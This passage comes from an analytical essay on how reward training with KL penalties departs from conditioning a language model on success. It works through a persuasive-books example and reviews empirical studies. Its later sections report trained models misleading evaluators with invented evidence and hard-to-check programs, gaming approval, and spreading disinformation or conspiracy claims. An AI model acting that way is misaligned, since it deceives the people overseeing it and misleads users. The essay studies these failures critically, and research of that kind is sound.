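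The same restricted model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution, but it would have passed less often. The version that best covered the valid sequences, by one measure, passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. When a model can't represent the filtered distribution, its designer may have to choose between a version that passes more often and one that she can forecast.

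Removing the restriction didn't completely solve the problem. A version that had access to both earlier symbols, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, still collapsed when training began with a small $\beta$. Starting from a model already trained with a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. So the result can depend on the path of training as well as its target, and a designer who knows only the reward and the final $\beta$ may not be able to predict it.

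### Aiming at the filtered model

The direction of the KL divergence is part of the problem. Training with a penalty reduces $D_{KL}(q,p_\beta)$, which averages over the outputs of the tuned model $q$. This divergence rises sharply when the model writes texts that the target $p_\beta$ would hardly ever produce, but only slightly when it leaves out texts that the target would produce. The opposite direction, $D_{KL}(p_*,q)$, averages over the outputs of the filtered model $p_*$, so it is large when the tuned model leaves out many valid answers.

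In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) built a method that can use either direction or a compromise between them. A setting, $\alpha$, controls the balance, with values near 0 favouring coverage of the valid answers and values near 1 favouring a high pass rate. They tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Each version of the model was trained on about 10,000 problems, then made 256 attempts at each of 200 new ones.

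| Training | Success on one attempt | At least one success in 256 | Variety of proof steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% | 2.81 |
| Reward, no penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 1.64 |
| Reward, strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% | 2.67 |
| Filtered model, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% | 2.65 |
| Filtered model, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% | 1.57 |

The last column measures how evenly each model spread its choices over Lean's proof commands. Training on reward alone made single attempts much more reliable, but the model lost the ability to solve some problems. With 16 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved more. On one problem that the researchers examined closely, the model trained on reward alone wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

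With $\alpha=0.25$, the model kept most of its variety and solved more problems than any other version, though only four more out of 200 than the base model. An ordinary KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$ did almost as well. That is better than the GPT-Neo experiments suggested, but it fits Dymetman's analysis, in which a small $\beta$ causes the damage. With $\alpha=0.999$, the target was still the filtered model, but the results were close to those of plain reward. The resulting model therefore depends as much on how training measures the distance to its target as on the target itself.

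Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model. They also measured how varied the proofs were, not whether anyone could forecast them. A model could use as many different commands as before but in proportions that nobody expected. But a model that has gone from many proofs to one has left the filtered distribution, so the loss of variety is good evidence that a forecast based on that distribution would fail.

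### Which condition has the model learned?

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, applies the Bayesian view to alignment in general, which he describes as conditioning a base model on evidence about what people prefer. A bolder hypothesis is that fine-tuning on human feedback does this inside large models. The tuned model would still predict text, but as if some condition were true, such as that a helpful expert wrote the text. If so, a designer could forecast its behaviour by asking what texts that meet the condition are usually like.

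But she would have to know which condition it was, and the reward doesn't determine that. Suppose she rewards positive sentiment again. The model might come to write as if the author were a kind person, or as if the text were an advertisement. Both earn the reward, so she couldn't tell them apart by the pass rate, but scenes of people helping each other are probably much more common in the first case.

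The ideal filtered model has an unambiguous condition, which is that the text passes the test, and all passing texts keep their relative probabilities. Real training leaves the condition uncertain because it rewards only a limited sample of outputs, and the network can generalise from them to a different condition. The small models in the code and translation experiments behaved as if the condition were "this function is short" or "this sentence ends with a list of digits". Johnston's claim that goal misgeneralisation doesn't happen under full control is true of the ideal filtered model, but training had not produced that model in these experiments.

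A designer can reduce the doubt by giving the model the condition explicitly. Korbak's thesis compared several ways to use human preferences during pretraining. The most effective was to train the model on text together with scores for how acceptable it was, so that the designer could later ask for text with a good score. The designer then knows which score she has asked for, but how it affects the model's output still depends on the training texts that had that score.

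A designer can also check a tuned model against the filtered one by generating texts from the base model, discarding those that fail the test, and comparing the rest with the tuned model's output on whatever features she cares about. For the GPT-2 functions, she would have to generate fewer than two texts for each one she kept, compared with about 170 for the French translations. That number keeps rising as the test gets harder to pass, which is also when her own forecasts are least reliable.

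## What changes when the model only partly controls what is rewarded?

When the reward depends on a reader as well as a book, the model can only choose a book with some chance of success. Let $s(x)$ be that chance for a book $x$, averaged over the people who might read it. When the model fully controls the reward, $s(x)$ is always 0 or 1, and ideal fine-tuning produces the filtered model. Johnston warns that when $s(x)$ falls between 0 and 1, the tuned model's books can be quite unlike the books that succeeded in the past, even if training works perfectly.

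### The forcing set

*When can a mimic surprise you?* keeps the KL penalty and the reward that led to the filtered model, 0 for a success and minus infinity for a failure. A book that fails with one reader in a million now has an average reward of minus infinity, the same as a book that persuades nobody, and so does a model that might write either one. To avoid this, the model must write only books that succeed with every reader. Johnston calls these books the forcing set, $X_F$. They all have a reward of 0, so the KL penalty determines how likely the model is to write each one. As with the filtered model, the books keep their relative probabilities from the base model, so the result is the base model conditioned on the book being in the forcing set.

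A designer who forecasts by recalling the books that persuaded people is conditioning on something else. Her forecast is

$$P(x\mid\text{success})=\frac{p(x)\,s(x)}{\bar s},\qquad \bar s=\sum_x p(x)\,s(x),$$

where $\bar s$ is the base model's overall success rate. An unreliable book still counts in this forecast, in proportion to how often it works.

Johnston states a bound for the case of almost perfect control. Suppose that a share $\delta$ of the successes comes from outside the forcing set, and that $\delta$ is smaller than some $\epsilon$. For any set of books $A$, such as comedies, the forecast and the result then differ by less than $2\epsilon$. In fact $\epsilon$ is enough. Splitting the successes into those inside and outside the forcing set gives

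$$P(A\mid\text{success})=(1-\delta)\,P(A\mid X_F)+\delta\,P(A\mid\text{success},\,x\notin X_F),$$

and subtracting $P(A\mid X_F)$ from both sides gives

$$\left|P(A\mid\text{success})-P(A\mid X_F)\right|=\delta\left|P(A\mid\text{success},\,x\notin X_F)-P(A\mid X_F)\right|\le\delta<\epsilon.$$

The first line holds because books in the forcing set always succeed, so learning that one succeeded adds no information about it. The second holds because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If 98% of successes come from the forcing set, a designer who forecasts from past successes will be wrong by at most two percentage points on any question about the books, but if only 7% do, she can be wrong by as much as 93 points.

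### Three kinds of book

Suppose that 98.9% of the base model's books are ordinary and persuade 1% of readers. Another 1% are strong and persuade 30%. The remaining 0.1% are trivially true, like the books about the blue sky, and persuade everyone. If the model writes 100,000 books and one person reads each, 989 ordinary books, 300 strong ones and 100 truisms persuade their readers. Most of the persuasive books are therefore ordinary ones that happened to reach a receptive reader.

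Johnston's infinite penalty would leave only the truisms. With the more usual reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, a book's average reward is $s(x)$, and the tilted distribution multiplies the book's base probability by $e^{s(x)/\beta}$. The table compares the results.

| Model | Ordinary | Strong | Trivially true | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
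| Conditioned on success | 71% | 22% | 7% | 14% |
| 0-or-1 reward, $\beta=0.2$ | 84% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| 0-or-1 reward, $\beta=0.1$ | 5% | 1% | 94% | 95% |
| Johnston's reward | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

No choice of $\beta$ reproduces the second row. Conditioning multiplies the probability of a strong book by 30 times as much as that of an ordinary one, because strong books succeed 30 times as often. Training does the same only if $e^{0.29/\beta}=30$, which requires $\beta$ to be about 0.085. But conditioning also favours a truism over a strong book by a factor of 3.3, and to match that, training would need a $\beta$ of about 0.58. At $\beta=0.2$, the trained model happens to persuade as many readers as the conditioned one, but it writes far fewer strong books. Their share does not rise much above 4% at any $\beta$.

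A designer who knew all the numbers in this example could calculate the 94% in advance. Johnston makes a similar point about the forcing set, which the designer could condition on if she knew what was in it. But she may not be able to learn this from experience. If she knows of a thousand books, each read by one person, about fourteen persuaded their reader, and perhaps one of those was a truism. She can't conclude from one success that truisms always succeed, and the result of training depends heavily on whether they do. If truisms persuaded only 60% of readers, their share at $\beta=0.1$ would be 24% instead of 94%, but their share of past successes would only fall from 7% to 4%.

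### Averaging over luck

The two calculations differ because training averages over readers before it tilts the distribution. It works out that an ordinary book earns 0.01 on average, then multiplies the book's probability by $e^{0.01/\beta}$. Suppose instead that it tilted each reading separately, using a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ if the reader agreed and 1 if not, and averaged afterwards. The factor for a book would then be

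$$1-s(x)+s(x)\,e^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, this factor is about 221 for an ordinary book, 6,609 for a strong one and 22,026 for a truism. These factors are almost proportional to the chances of success, and the resulting mix is 71% ordinary books, 22% strong ones and 7% truisms. The reward and penalty are the same as before, and only the order of the two steps has changed.

Tilting each reading separately would be correct if the model could choose its readers as well as its books, with the same KL penalty on both. It could then keep writing ordinary books and choose a sympathetic reader for each one. A real model cannot choose its readers, so it can raise its success rate only by changing the books.

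Tilting would match conditioning again if the reward for a book were $\beta\ln s(x)$. For any $\beta$, tilting would then multiply the book's probability by $e^{\ln s(x)}=s(x)$, as conditioning does. With this reward, raising $s(x)$ from 1% to 30% adds almost three times as much reward as raising it from 30% to 100%. With the plain reward, the second step adds more than twice as much as the first.

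Johnston's reward is also a logarithm, since $\ln 1=0$ and $\ln 0$ is minus infinity. It takes the logarithm of each reader's response and then averages, so a single failure makes a book's reward minus infinity. Averaging the responses before taking the logarithm instead gives the distribution of successful books, at least when $\beta=1$, as in his formula. The forcing set therefore results from taking the logarithm before averaging, as well as from chance itself.

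*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a practical counterpart to the logarithmic reward. It shows that to condition a model on its response being good, meaning that a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, the reward should be $\ln s$, where $s$ is the probability that the response is good. Standard preference training uses a score that behaves like the log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, which keeps growing as success becomes more certain. In the paper's example with $\beta=1$, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes it about ten times as likely relative to its rival under the standard score, but only 1.01 times as likely under $\ln s$.

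Log-odds would be a poor reward for the books. If truisms persuaded 99.9% of readers, they would make up almost 99% of the output even at $\beta=1$. If they persuaded everyone, their reward would be infinite and the output would contain only the forcing set.

Wang and colleagues tested their reward on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, which they tuned to be helpful and harmless. The transformed reward improved the model more than the standard one at every strength of KL penalty they tried. When they rewarded both properties together using the standard scores, the model usually got worse at one of them, and its overall quality fell once it had moved far from the starting model. Other models judged the outputs, and the study measured quality, not whether anyone could predict the outputs. Still, the results suggest that bringing a reward closer to conditioning need not reduce performance.

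The drawback is that the designer needs a good estimate of $s(x)$ for every text, but each reader gives her only a yes or a no. Small errors matter a great deal when success is rare. If an ordinary book persuades 1% of readers and she estimates 2%, training will give the book twice the weight it should have.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also replaces success with its logarithm, but it takes the logarithm of the model's overall pass rate on each question, which gives more weight in training to questions the model usually gets wrong. On a single request for a persuasive book, the logarithm is highest when the pass rate is highest, so without a penalty the highest-scoring model would still write only truisms.

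### Training on past successes

A designer can aim at the conditioned distribution without estimating anyone's chance of being persuaded. She lets the model write many books, gives each one to a reader, discards those that fail to persuade and trains the model to imitate the rest. Each book appears among the successes in proportion to $p(x)s(x)$, so a model that imitated them perfectly would produce the mix she expects, with 71% ordinary books, 22% strong ones and 7% truisms. Developers often use this method, called success conditioning, to tune a language model on its own correct answers.

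Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this simple procedure solves an optimisation problem of its own. The problem measures change by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(q,p)=\sum_x\frac{(q(x)-p(x))^2}{p(x)},$$

which becomes very large when the new model often writes something that the old one rarely wrote. For a single choice, such as which book to write, the success-conditioned model has the highest success rate of all models within a certain chi-squared distance of the base model. The data set that distance, not the designer. It equals what Russo calls action-influence,

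$$I=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\bar s^{\,2}},$$

where the variance is over the books the base model writes. Action-influence is high when some of the model's choices succeed much more often than others.

The theorem comes with an identity, which is easy to check for a single choice. Weighting each book by its chance of success gives a new success rate of $\sum_x p(x)s(x)^2/\bar s$. The improvement relative to the old rate is

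$$\frac{\sum_x p(x)s(x)^2}{\bar s^{\,2}}-1=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\bar s^{\,2}}=I,$$

and the chi-squared divergence of the new model from the old one is also $I$. For the three kinds of book, all three quantities are about 9.4. The success rate rises from 1.4% to 14.4%, a gain of 9.4 times the original rate. No model within that distance could make truisms more than about 10% of its output. The model trained with $\beta=0.1$ is at a distance of about 890.

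Russo extends the identity to sequences of choices and proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate. When this method fails, it does so because it barely changes the model's behavior. In his example, a gambler plays two slot machines equally often, one paying out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%. The worse machine produces 49.5% of the wins and the better one 50.5%, so imitating the wins raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which closes only 1% of the gap to always playing the better machine. The action-influence is 0.0001. By contrast, training on the plain reward with $\beta=0.001$ would make the gambler choose the better machine more than 99.99% of the time.

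The identity could also let a designer check the improvement without recruiting new readers. She can use the two models' probabilities on the successes she has already collected to estimate how far the model has moved, and to first order that distance equals the improvement. But the identity assumes perfect imitation. Russo's paper is theoretical and leaves open how well the check works with limited data and real networks.

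Developers often repeat the process, and the caution soon disappears. Filtering the conditioned model's output again multiplies each book's probability by another factor of $s(x)$, which gives about 5% ordinary books, 45% strong ones and 50% truisms, and persuades 64% of readers. Truisms make up 79% of the output after a third round and more than 99% after six, and in the limit only the forcing set is left.

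Filtering twice amounts to keeping the books that would persuade two randomly chosen readers in a row. Only about 200 of every 100,000 books from the base model would pass that test, compared with 1,389 for a single reader. A designer could forecast the result if she knew what such books were like, but each round makes her forecast depend on books she has seen less often.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is closely related to this repeated filtering. Russo shows that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, moves the model one small step towards its successful outputs, collects fresh outputs from the changed model and repeats. A single complete round of filtering instead trains the model towards the original model's successes throughout, which are the ones the designer knows about. Her ability to forecast the result therefore depends partly on how often the developers collect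 new data.

### Policies that count on luck

Researchers in reinforcement learning have usually treated conditioning on success as the mistake. Their concern began with methods such as Decision Transformer (2021), which learns from records of past games to predict the next move given the final score. Users get the model to play well by asking for a high score, and it makes the moves that usually came before one.

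*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows how imitating high-scoring games fails when chance affects the score. In its gambling example, the records contain three actions equally often. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is $-2.5$. The third never pays exactly 1. Of the games that paid 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A model that imitates those games gambles a third of the time and averages $-0.17$, although the safe action would pay 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the games that paid 1 leave out the gamble's losses.

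This result is consistent with Russo's proof that success conditioning never does harm, because the two use different measures. If success means a reward of exactly 1, imitation raises the success rate from 50% to 83%. Only the average reward falls, and the filter did not use that average.

Paster and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect learner, such a model can reliably deliver what someone asks of it if and only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about the environment's chance events. The books don't meet this condition, because an ordinary book's success means that it found an unusually receptive reader. They would meet it only if every success came from the forcing set, which is Johnston's case of perfect control.

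Their solution is to group past games in a way that carries no information about luck, then condition on each group's average score. On three tasks where the best possible average was 1, this scored 1.0 at gambling, 0.99 at Connect Four and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on the score itself gave $-0.02$, 0.80 and 0.57. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues take a similar approach in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022). In their example, one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1% and another always gives 10. A model asked for 100 picks the first action, which gives only 1 on average. They argue that a good policy should choose the best actions and average over everything it can't control.

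That is good advice for a gambler, but applied to the books it means grouping them by kind and asking for the kind with the highest average success, which produces only truisms. These researchers consider that result correct, while Johnston's designer is surprised by it. They judge a model by the reward it earns, whereas Johnston asks whether someone who knows the past successes can predict what the model will do. Counting on luck is an error when the reward covers everything the designer wants, as money does in a casino. But if the reward leaves out something she cares about, giving credit to lucky books preserves some of the variety that came with success in the past.

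Conditioning can also favour luck too much. Russo considers a hundred slot machines, of which ninety-nine usually pay close to 0 or close to 1 and average 0.5, while one steadily pays around 0.9. If a payout above 0.8 counts as a success, the steady machine succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%, so imitation moves towards the steady machine. If the threshold is 0.99, the rates are about 1.5% and 6%, so imitation moves towards the volatile ones. Similarly, a designer who keeps only the books that a single reader gave a perfect score may end up with books that people either love or hate.

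A model trained on successful books can at least reproduce what those books were like, because a book is finished before any reader responds. A conversation also includes the other person's replies, which the model doesn't write. Successful conversations disproportionately involve agreeable people, but a model trained on those conversations can imitate only its own side. Russo makes the general point that imitation copies the actions but can't recreate the luck. So even a designer who trains only once on past successes should not expect the new conversations to resemble them.

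### Problems with the blue-sky example

Johnston's version of the book example contains a slip. His formula gives each book a 1% chance of persuading its reader, whatever it argues. We could then learn nothing about a book from its success, and the forcing set would be empty. Every model would score minus infinity, so training would not favour blue skies. He presumably meant that 1% was the average over all books. The forcing set can then make up at most 1% of the base model's output, and the example works much as he describes.

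The forcing set is also fragile. If one reader in a thousand misunderstands the question and answers at random, no book is certain to succeed and the set is empty. Johnston acknowledged that he chose the infinite penalty to make his point, not because it was a good idea. The argument is more robust with a finite reward. If truisms persuade 99.9% of readers, the forcing set is empty, but with $\beta=0.1$ they still make up 94% of the tuned model's output. A few unusual books need only be much more reliable than the rest to dominate the output.

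A more important weakness is that the model is rewarded when readers agree with it, so it can get the reward by writing truisms, which don't change anyone's mind. A designer who wanted to change minds could ask readers what they thought beforehand and reward the model only when someone who had disagreed came to agree.

Suppose that strong books change the minds of 20% of readers, ordinary ones 0.5% and truisms none. If the designer rewards changed minds, truisms no longer have an advantage. Strong books account for 29% of past successes, but with $\beta=0.02$ they make up more than 99% of the tuned model's output. The designer's forecast from past successes is again badly wrong, though she may be delighted with the result. The better reward removes the truisms but not the effect that produced them. Among strong books, training will still favour whichever kind changes minds most reliably,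 which could be honest or manipulative.

In the same example, the base model changes the minds of 0.7% of readers. Conditioning on agreement raises this to 4.7%, because it increases the share of strong books. If she goes on rewarding agreement, training with $\beta=0.2$ raises it to only about 1.1%, and training with $\beta=0.1$ lowers it to 0.2%, below the base model's rate. The gap between training and conditioning that makes the forecast fail here also makes an imperfect but useful measure harmful.

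### Is weak control a new condition for Goodhart's law?

The details of Manheim and Garrabrant's categories determine how much Johnston's point about weak control adds to their list. In their basic model, someone can observe a metric but not the goal behind it, and keeps every state of the world whose metric exceeds a threshold. When this selects for noise as well as quality, they call it regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind to handle, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for the noise.

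The blue-sky books fit better in the category of extreme conditions, or extremal Goodhart. The old relationship can fail there because someone learned too simple a rule from limited data or because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Among ordinary and strong books, agreement and changed minds rise together. At 100% agreement this no longer holds, because the only books there are truisms. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little warning. In the book example, halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the share of truisms from 12% to 94%.

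The example also resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. The effect occurs when an incentive leads an agent to change something that had been constant or unnoticed. Most authors argue for theses that someone might dispute, so a designer who studies real books may never think about how obvious a thesis is, even though the model can vary this.

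Johnston mentions causal failure as a separate problem. A designer's records might show that long books persuade more people, but only because sympathetic readers are the only ones who finish them. Making the model write longer books would then persuade nobody new. *Opinion merging for AI control* concedes that the original problems might return for this reason when a designer wants to change the world rather than just get a certain kind of text.

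So the existing categories can describe the blue-sky books without mentioning control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, a later mathematical account, doesn't need control either. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which form occurs depends on how often the measure and the goal are extremely far apart. Truisms are one of these rare, extreme cases, because everyone agrees with them and nobody changes their mind.

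Control does matter when deciding what the threshold applies to. A high threshold on a book's average success with all readers keeps only the truisms, while the same threshold on a single reader's response keeps every book that happened to succeed, most of them ordinary. The two selections are the same under full control but differ under partial control, where the designer's experience comes from individual successes while training favours high averages. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the metric is a fixed function of the state, with no separation between the part of the state that an agent chooses and the part left to chance. Johnston was right that this condition was missing, but it explains when the known failures will surprise someone rather than adding a fifth kind of failure.

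"Weak control" is also a slightly misleading name for the condition, because the problem doesn't always get worse as control weakens. Control can be measured as the share of the variation in outcomes that depends on the choice of book, $\mathrm{Var}(s)/\bar s(1-\bar s)$. This is 100% when the text alone decides the outcome, and training then moves the model toward the filtered model that the designer expects. It is 0% when every book has the same chance, as in Johnston's formula taken literally, and a 0-or-1 reward then leaves the model unchanged. For the three kinds of book, it is about 13%. At that level, the model influences its readers enough for training to favor the reliable books, but not enough for the designer to identify those books from past successes.

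## What happens when models are trained on people's reactions?

The most direct test of Johnston's warning is to train models on people's reactions. Several research groups have done this, usually to find out whether a model that gets better at winning people over also becomes less honest. If it does, the cause could be the model's weak control over those reactions. It could also be a flawed reward, since people also approve of things the designer doesn't want.

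The two explanations differ in how large the side effects should be. Suppose 3% of a base model's messages contain a false claim, but 5% of its persuasive messages do. With full control and ideal training, the tuned model's messages would match the base model's persuasive ones, so 5% would contain a false claim. With partial control, the figure could be much higher or lower. A rise in false claims is therefore evidence of weak control only if the new rate exceeds the rate among the base model's persuasive messages. Researchers have seldom made that comparison, so most of the evidence is indirect.

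### Choosing persuasive replies and imitating persuasive dialogues

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to move them towards a particular view, and rated the statements again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference from a control group that had no such conversation. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so participants had not changed their ratings just to be polite to the chatbot.

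Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making small and large versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 more persuasive. In one, called reply selection, they fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. Llama then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 percentage points to a baseline effect of 7.3 and lowered the share of accurate factual claims by 2.22 points. This training did not change Llama itself, which wrote the same kinds of replies as before.

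To train by imitation, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from an earlier experiment. Persuasion rose by only 0.26 points, statistically indistinguishable from no change, but the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 points.

Reply selection probably made Llama less accurate by leading it to make more factual claims. Conversations with selected replies contained about 1.15 more checkable claims, and models that made more claims were generally more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims than under the ordinary instruction to argue from facts, but was no more persuasive. The false claims look like a by-product of making so many claims, and the reward did not discourage inaccuracy.

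Choosing among 12 replies changes a model's output only mildly. A reply has to be among the candidates to win, so selection can't make any reply more than 12 times as likely as before. In the earlier example with three kinds of book, if a judge knew each book's exact chance of success, picking the best of 12 would raise the share of truisms from 0.1% to 1.2% and of strong books from 1% to 11%. Training with $\beta=0.1$ raised the share of truisms to 94%. The small loss of accuracy under reply selection therefore doesn't reliably predict what would happen if developers trained the speaker against the same predictions.

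The weak result for imitation is roughly what we would expect from Russo's theorem on success conditioning if opinion change depended more on the listener than on the reply. But the Llama model was already instructed to persuade, so it may simply have had little left to learn about persuasion from the dialogues, which came from several models, including GPT-4o. The gain in accuracy fits this explanation, because imitating more accurate speakers should make a model more accurate.

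Reply selection increased persuasiveness less in models that their developers had already post-trained heavily. It added 0.63 points on average to a baseline of 9.8, perhaps because these models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. Differences in the developers' post-training had a larger effect. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they could not tell whether training on people's reactions caused these differences.

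### Learning from persuasive writing

Imitation worked better in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with a small Llama model already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still declined to write persuasively, so they trained it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it on a collection of persuasive arguments. Finally, they gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had shifted readers' opinions more.

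The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. On their scale, texts from the conspiracy-trained model moved readers' opinions by 0.10 on average. This rose to 0.18 after the model was trained on persuasive arguments and to 0.19 after the training on pairs. A neutral text moved opinions by 0.06 and GPT-4's arguments by 0.05. Of the two gains from training, only the one from persuasive arguments was statistically significant.

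Only the pairs carried information about readers' reactions. The arguments in the imitation stage were examples of persuasive writing, whether or not they had persuaded anyone. This may explain why the results differed from those of the British experiments, where Llama could already argue on request. The pairs came from the same collection as the arguments and may have added little new information, so the result doesn't show that training on reactions is useless. Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, and the effects depended on what readers thought beforehand.

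Learning to persuade can change when a model persuades as well as how effectively. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) removed the deceptive arguments from the same collection and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the roughly one thousand that remained, which were on harmless topics. They then tested the model without asking it to persuade anyone. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and they measured how often the model tried to convince the user of it.

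The rate rose from 23% to 59% for conspiracy theories and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims. In one conversation, a user condemned kidnapping and torture, and the model replied that such extreme measures might sometimes be necessary. Chang and colleagues counted attempts but did not measure whether they would have worked. The training did not use readers' reactions, so neither weak control over readers nor a flawed reward can explain the change. It is an example of imperfect control in the wider sense of control over what training teaches.

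### Competing for sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news article, a model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, and the researchers trained the small model to imitate the message that the majority preferred. This is close to a single round of success conditioning. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to be truthful throughout.

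After training with text feedback, Llama beat its untrained version in 55.9% of comparisons for sales, 54.9% for elections and 52.4% for social media. Qwen's figures were 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages containing each.

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
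|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or from about 17 to 49 posts in 1,024. Some of these errors were small, such as reporting 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78. Llama's rate fell, and after training the two models wrote disinformation about equally often.

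The increases don't track success very closely either. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, although its pitches sold hardly any better. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these came from different versions of the training. The version with the 6.3% sales gain had a 5.7% rise in deception.

Some results also depended on the makeup of the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by attributes such as age, education and income, the models again became more successful, and populism and misrepresentation again increased. On average, however, disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. In their one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons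 (56.2%), almost the same share as in the simulation. This supports the simulated gains in sales appeal but doesn't show whether real customers would have noticed or punished the false claims.

The audience's preferences don't seem to fully account for Qwen's disinformation. Choosing between two messages can at most double the chance of any message. A model that perfectly imitated the winning posts would therefore write disinformation in at most 3.3% of posts, assuming that the training articles resembled the test articles. Qwen's rate was 4.0% without text feedback and 4.8% with it. The 4.0% rate is close enough to the limit that the difference could be noise, but the 4.8% rate suggests that Qwen learned more than its audience had selected, possibly from predicting the comments.

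### Convincing evaluators

Developers more often rely on evaluators, whose judgements they use to train a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

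Paid evaluators then judged the outputs, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Approval rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points for the two question-answering models and by 14.3 points for the programs, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% and from 46.7% to 70.2% for the answers, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for the programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests.

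Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The tasks stayed the same while the reward changed, which suggests that a flawed reward was the problem. The model also had complete control over the training reward, which came from a reward model or automatic tests.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) seriously criticized the question-answering results. They found that the reward model had never seen the stories and that the answering model had seen them cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. A model can hardly learn to answer such questions correctly, so it can only learn to sound correct. When they gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer Llama and made some smaller changes,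 accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they withheld the missing text again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on other details of the setup.

In a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that the setup is realistic because busy people can't check long articles either. That is a fair description of much real supervision, but the people in their experiment had the stories in front of them. The programming result is better supported, because cut-off text affected only about a third of the problems, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators for either task.

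### Pleasing users

Users' ratings are cheaper than paid evaluations, and they come with information about the person giving them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model, then trained it towards the best-rated ones and away from the worst. The original model had been through safety training and rarely did anything harmful.

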